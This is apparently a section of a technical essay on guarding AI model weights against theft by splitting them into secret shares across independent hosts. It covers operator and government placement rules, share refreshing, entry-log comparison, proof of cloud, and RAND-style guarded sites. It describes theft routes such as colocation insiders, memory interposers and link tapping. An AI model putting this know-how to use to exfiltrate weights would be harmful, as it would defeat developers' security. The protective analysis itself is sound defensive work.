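Suppose three hosts each hold one share of a 2-of-3 split, two of them in operator X's buildings and the third in operator Y's. X can reach two shares, which is enough to rebuild the weights. Now suppose five hosts each hold one share of a 3-of-5 split, with two in X's buildings and the other three each with a different operator. X can still reach only two shares, so it can't rebuild the weights alone.

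For larger arrangements, the developer can list, for each actor a, the set R(a) of holders whose shares that actor could get. The rule is then

|R(a)| ≤ k − 1 for every actor a,

where |R(a)| is the number of holders in the set. If a holder keeps copies of the same share at several sites, it belongs to R(a) as soon as the actor can reach one of them. With fresh splits, the developer checks each group of matching sites separately.

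Here is an invented 3-of-5 placement:

| Holder | Operator | Operator's owner | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Fund P | Virginia |
| 2 | X | Fund P | Virginia |
| 3 | Y | Fund P | Frankfurt |
| 4 | Z | Fund Q | Frankfurt |
| 5 | None, owns its building | None | Tokyo |

No operator can reach more than two holders, and neither can any government if it can reach only the sites on its own soil. But Fund P owns both X and Y, so it can reach holders 1, 2 and 3, and the placement fails. Moving holder 3 into Z's building fixes this. If holder 3 is an American company, though, the US government can still order it to hand over data it keeps in Frankfurt, so that government can reach three holders. The developer would then need a different company as holder 3.

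A developer may reasonably decide to ignore a passive fund, but it should make that decision deliberately, after finding out who the owners are.

Owning buildings gives a quick way to satisfy the rule for operators. If at least n − k + 1 holders own their buildings, at most k − 1 are left to rent, so no colocation operator can reach k. One such holder is enough for a 2-of-2 split, two for 2-of-3 and three for 3-of-5. (Contractors can still work in several of the buildings.)

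The rule for governments is much harder to satisfy, because hosts that compute together have to be close. At the earlier figure of 4,000 swaps per token, holders in Frankfurt and Tokyo would wait about three minutes for each token. Two holders in the same city are almost always under the same government. A few pairs of nearby cities, such as Copenhagen and Malmö, are in different countries, and holders there would wait around half a second per token. Most developers who want to run the model on the shares will have to drop the government part of the rule and apply the rest.

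### What a higher threshold buys

Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a dishonest insider at any one operator, that the insider gets every share in that operator's buildings, and that the operators are independent. The chance of losing the weights in a year is then:

| Split | Operators | Chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | One houses two holders | 1 in 100 |
| 2-of-3 | All different | About 1 in 3,400 |
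| 3-of-5 | One houses two holders | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 3-of-5 | All different | About 1 in 100,000 |

The two middle rows are exactly equal, so under these assumptions going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes up for one shared operator. The overlap still matters, because an insider at X needs only one partner at any other operator, whereas with five different operators a theft takes three insiders. A developer worried about two actors working together can apply the rule to every pair of sets, so that no two sets together contain k holders.

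Raising the threshold requires more storage at each host or more hosts online. With replicated secret sharing, a 3-of-5 split has ten pieces and each host stores six of them, so if each piece is 8 terabytes, every host stores 48 terabytes. Shamir's method keeps each share at 8 terabytes, but multiplying two Shamir shares doubles the degree of the polynomial. The simplest way to multiply therefore needs 2k − 1 hosts online for a threshold of k, which is all five hosts in a 3-of-5 split.

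The rule must also cover the supplier of the random numbers used for multiplication. Those numbers unmask the hosts' messages, as in the earlier meet-me room example, so a thief needs to reach only the supplier and one host. A developer could place two share holders with different operators and still lose that independence by putting the supplier's server in a building that belongs to one of those operators. The hosts can generate the random numbers jointly instead, but this takes more computing and more traffic.

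### How deployed systems treat the problem

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a protocol that depends on two organisations staying independent. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes how to collect statistics from many users without seeing any one person's answer. Each user's device splits its answer into two shares and sends one to each of two servers, called aggregators. The aggregators add up their shares separately, and only the totals are combined. Individual answers stay hidden as long as one aggregator follows the protocol.

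The short "Infrastructure Diversity" section in version 20 of the draft, dated 21 October 2026, tells deployments to avoid "common dependencies that would enable a single vendor to reassemble measurements". Its example is two aggregators that store unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage service, whose owner could then combine the shares.

This is the same problem as a common operator, one layer higher. The wording is general enough to cover a colocation operator, but the section doesn't mention buildings and gives no method for checking. It also uses a lower-case "should", whereas the IETF writes its formal requirements in capitals. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest elsewhere that a device could show its user who the aggregators are and ask for consent. The user would see two company names but not who owns the buildings that house their servers.

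The omission matters less for statistics than for weights. An aggregator can discard its share of each answer after adding it to the total, so a thief has limited time to steal both shares. A share of a model's weights may stay on the same machine for months.

Signal, the encrypted messaging app, wants people who lose their phones to be able to recover the secret key that protects their account, but it doesn't want to hold that key itself. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, which splits the key across three clouds and three kinds of TEE: Intel's SGX at Microsoft, AMD's SEV-SNP at Google, and Amazon's own Nitro. The split is 3-of-3, so a phone needs an answer from all three to rebuild the key, and an attacker who takes over two of the clouds and their chips still can't get it.

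To recover the key, the user types a PIN, and the phone sends a disguised version of it to the TEE in each cloud. Each TEE combines the disguised PIN with a secret number it keeps for that user and sends back the result, without learning the PIN. The phone then computes the key from the three results. After a fixed number of tries, each TEE deletes its secret number, so nobody can keep guessing. An attacker who breaks all three TEEs still has to guess the PIN, but can make unlimited guesses.

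Signal considered spreading the system over separate organisations, as cryptographers usually propose, but decided that reliable and trustworthy ones were difficult and expensive to find. It therefore runs all the software itself and uses TEEs partly to stop its own staff from abusing the system. Split weights could face the same problem, because their hosts must be independent and trustworthy and also have large numbers of GPUs.

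Connell and colleagues designed against physical attacks within each cloud. Someone who tampers with a server's memory might reset the counter that limits PIN guesses. Signal therefore keeps copies of the data on several servers in each cloud and, in production, requires enough of them to agree that an attacker would have to reset more than two at once. By July 2024 millions of people were using an initial version, and the full system was being moved into production. It cost a quarter of a cent per user per year.

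The paper defines a separate "trust domain" as a cluster of servers on different hardware in a different cloud. Two clouds that rent space from the same colocation operator would therefore count as separate. The paper names the cloud regions used in its speed test but not the buildings. Microsoft and Amazon both supplied servers in Virginia, and Microsoft and Google both supplied servers in Iowa, but no state had servers from all three.

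How much this matters depends on how much the three clouds rent. If one site is chosen at random from each cloud, DC Byte's figures put the chance that all three are rented at 40% × 30% × 20%, or 2.4%. With the illustrative market fractions used earlier, the chance that all three are rented from the same operator is about 1 in 1,100. If each cloud has seven copies, there are 343 combinations, and the expected number with a common operator is about 0.3. A common operator is therefore plausible, but its technicians would still have to defeat three kinds of TEE. The physical attacks of autumn 2025 worked on both Intel and AMD chips, which weakens Signal's assumption that attackers won't break different kinds at the same time. On the evidence so far, protection against someone with physical access to all three depends more on Amazon's chips than Signal probably intended.

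Signal's design doesn't transfer directly to model weights. Its three clouds never exchange messages with one another, so they can be on different continents, and the user waits about a third of a second. Share holders that jointly perform multiplications must exchange messages, so they can't be so far apart. Using different chips is also harder, since most large models run on Nvidia's GPUs.

### Making stolen shares go stale

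Refreshing the shares stops a thief from combining copies taken months apart. The two hosts agree on a random number, which host A adds to its share and host B subtracts from its own.

In the earlier example, A held 200 and B held 93. If the random number is 70, A's share becomes 270, which wraps to 14, and B's becomes 23. These still add up to 37. But a thief with A's old share and B's new one gets 200 + 23 = 223, which reveals nothing as long as the 70 stays secret.

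Shamir shares work in much the same way. The shares of 37 for three hosts were 137, 237 and 80, on the line 37 + 100x (modulo 257). Adding a random line through zero, say 30x, changes them to 167, 40 and 170. The new line still equals 37 at x = 0, but a thief who combines host 1's old share with host 2's new one gets 234.

The hosts need a separate random number for every weight, which they can generate from a shared 32-byte key instead of sending terabytes to each other. They must delete that key afterwards, because a thief who finds it on B's server can undo the refresh by computing 23 + 70 = 93, which fits A's old share again. They must also destroy the old shares, including any on backups and failed drives. The reliable way to do this is to encrypt each period's share with a new disk key and erase the old key.

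Refreshing shares takes relatively little time or drive life. Rewriting an 8-terabyte share takes about half an hour, and doing it daily writes roughly the full capacity of most servers' drives each day, which many server drives can tolerate for years. Coordination is harder, because both hosts have to switch at the same moment or the model will produce nonsense. With copied shares, every site of both hosts has to switch together. But if each pair of sites uses its own random numbers, a refresh also turns copied shares into fresh splits, so the developer can deliver one split everywhere and let each pair change it on arrival.

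If a technician gets one chance to copy A's disk and one to copy B's, on random days of the year, the two copies can always be combined if the shares are never refreshed. They can be combined about 8% of the time with monthly refreshing, 2% with weekly refreshing, and 0.3% with daily refreshing. Refreshing does not protect against a technician who can visit both cages in one shift, who is the greatest concern at a common operator. It works much better combined with control over who enters and when.

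Signal states in its code documentation that it would rather lose every secret in the system than leak one. The same rule suits share holders. Following it could leave some Signal users unable to recover their accounts, but an AI developer loses much less, because it has the complete weights and can send new shares the same day. Share holders can therefore erase their shares at the first sign of trouble, even if most alarms turn out to be false.

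### Repairs, links and enclosures

A share holder can keep the operator's technicians out of its servers by doing its own repairs, but staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. It is cheaper to keep a spare server running and leave broken ones switched off until an engineer's next visit. For a share that takes four servers, one spare raises the hardware cost at that site by a quarter. The share holders also have to use different maintenance firms. If both buy their servers from the same manufacturer, the same warranty engineer may open both holders' servers, even though their cages are in different operators' buildings.

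Encrypted links are the cheapest measure, and there is little excuse for leaving them out. They prevent someone tapping the meet-me room from reading a share in transit. But a tapper could record the encrypted share and later steal the key or break the encryption, which matters because weights may stay valuable for years. Signal's servers protect against this when they copy data to one another. They change keys as they go, so a key stolen later won't decrypt old traffic, and their key exchange should also withstand a future quantum computer. Share holders could do the same.

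Tamper-evident enclosures show whether someone has opened a server or rack. A stronger kind has sensors and a battery, and erases the keys as soon as the case opens, even if the power is off. This would stop someone from fitting an interposer to a running server's memory, which disk encryption can't prevent. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in small sealed boxes like this. A rack of AI servers is much harder to seal because it needs cooling pipes or a lot of airflow, and someone has to service it. Every legitimate repair would also erase the keys, so the holder would have to load the share again, which takes only minutes over a fast connection.

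### Comparing entry records

The share holders, or the developer on their behalf, can compare who entered each cage. If a technician visits each cage once for a good reason, neither holder will see anything unusual in its own records, but a comparison would show that the same person entered both cages.

The same person will often visit both cages for innocent reasons. Suppose 35 of the operator's staff can open both cages, and that in a month they make 12 visits to A's cage and 9 to B's, each by a random one of the 35. Of the 108 pairs of visits, about three would involve the same person. If the holders refresh their shares daily, only visits on the same day matter, and an innocent match would happen about once a year, which is rare enough for someone to investigate. Real technicians work in shifts, so the figure would be somewhat higher.

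The holders can also use the comparison to prevent theft, not just discover it. If both have asked the operator to get approval for each entry, each can refuse anyone who has entered the other's cage since the last refresh. The operator then has to send someone else or wait for the next day's refresh. A lone technician can no longer collect two matching shares through ordinary work orders. The rule fails if two technicians cooperate, if the operator declares an emergency, or if an administrator issues a badge in a false name.

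The holders can compare their lists of names without showing them to each other. Each can turn the names into codes with a shared secret key and compare only the codes. They would still learn that they have the same operator, but the developer ought to know that anyway.

### Proof of cloud

A TEE's attestation doesn't show where the chip is, so a thief with a stolen attestation key could be using a computer in a garage. A proof of cloud is meant to show whose facility the machine is in.

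Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes one design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). (Flashbots is a research company that works mainly on blockchains.) The design combines two sources of trust, the chip manufacturer and the data-center operator. It relies on a second security component called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what software a machine loaded when it started and signs the record. In a virtual machine, a software version of the TPM can do this job. Applied to a share holder, it would work roughly like this:

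1. The provider that runs the machines vouches for the signing keys of the TPMs in its own servers.
2. The share holder's program starts inside a TEE, and both the processor and the TPM record measurements of what the machine has loaded.
3. The processor signs a statement that it is a genuine chip running the agreed program. The TPM signs a statement that it belongs to a particular machine in the provider's fleet.
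4. The developer checks both signatures and checks that the measurements in the two statements match.
5. If everything fits, the developer releases the key to the share.

The design depends on the match in step 4, because without it a thief could pair a valid processor statement from a tampered machine at home with a valid TPM statement from an honest server rented in the cloud. Flashbots' design has run on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors.

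Intel has announced a scheme of its own, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Flashbots describes as aimed specifically at physical attacks. Judging by the name, the company that owns a machine vouches for it. The developer could then reject any machine that no company it trusts has vouched for, even if the machine's attestation is valid.

Both approaches would stop a thief working from a garage. They do much less against a colocation technician, because DCEA assumes that nobody tampers with hardware in the provider's data center. If a technician attaches an interposer to a share holder's server, the server still belongs to its owner and is still in the right building. A proof of cloud therefore narrows the possible thieves to people with access to the building, which includes a common operator's staff.

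The proof also leaves open whether two holders use different operators. Suppose Google vouches for one machine and Microsoft for the other. Both statements can be true even if the two companies rent the halls housing those machines from the same landlord. A neocloud that owns its servers might vouch for itself. The proof would show an overlap in one case, when a neocloud secretly rents its GPUs from the hyperscaler that holds the other share, because that hyperscaler would then vouch for both machines.

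If colocation operators signed proofs of cloud that named the building, the developer could compare the two buildings and refuse to release a key when they had the same operator. But operators don't own their tenants' servers, so their staff would have to examine and register each machine, which would give them one more reason to handle it. The operators would also be vouching for themselves. For now, the developer can learn more from the kind of register that DORA's supervisors use and from sending someone to look at the buildings.

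### One guarded site instead

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the model in one building that it trusts. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) proposes purpose-built sites that meet RAND's fifth and highest security level and protect trained models against the most advanced state attackers. RAND did not consider that level achievable in 2024, but it now thinks developers can build such sites with proven technology.

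The design divides the site's systems into strictly separated parts, some of them connected by data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. The weights could enter through such a link but could not leave through it. The most critical components do as little as possible, and engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that a component does exactly what its specification describes.

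The site still has to send out answers, but a low-bandwidth outbound connection is easier to guard than a high-bandwidth one. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to 2 terabytes. A 300-token reply is a little over a kilobyte of text, so a million replies a day come to about 1.2 gigabytes. Even if an attacker could replace every byte of every reply with stolen weights, the theft would take more than four years, and users would notice because they would get no answers.

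RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A model that browses the web or uses other companies' software would be poorly suited to one-way links, and companies that change their software every week would find these restrictions frustrating. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so the claim that such sites are feasible today is a judgement about components that has not yet been tested in a working building.

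| | One guarded site | Shares with independent holders |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest technician | Works near the complete weights, so the site depends on its own controls | Can reach one share, if the placement holds |
| Government with authority over the site | Can demand the weights | Can demand every share under its authority |
| Speed | Normal | Much slower, even within one city |
| Hardware | One set of servers | At least one full set per holder |
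| What the developer must check | One building and its staff | Every holder's operator, owner, landlord and contractors, repeatedly |

A single site seems better than splitting the weights for a developer that can control a building in a country it trusts. The model runs at full speed, there are no other tenants, and there is one perimeter to inspect. Splitting is more attractive when the developer has to use machines it doesn't control, for instance to serve customers in a country that requires local hosting. Splitting also protects better against an insider at the site, as long as the share holders are independent. Neither approach protects the developer's own copy of the weights.

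Keeping one share in a guarded site and the other in an ordinary colocation building gains little. Each holder has to do at least as much computing on its share as the whole model would need. A guarded site with enough GPUs for that could run the whole model itself, without a second host slowing it down. Splitting the model this way makes sense only if the developer doesn't fully trust the guarded site either, perhaps because someone else runs it.

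Splitting the key that decrypts the weights is a better use of secret sharing alongside a guarded site. The site stores the weights encrypted and can start the model only when k separate key holders each send their piece. An insider who steals the disks can't decrypt the weights without k key holders, although the running servers still have the weights in memory. Rebuilding a 32-byte key takes one message from each holder, so distance adds only a fraction of a second at start-up. The key holders can therefore be on different continents, in buildings with different operators and owners, and under different governments, which satisfies the whole placement rule.
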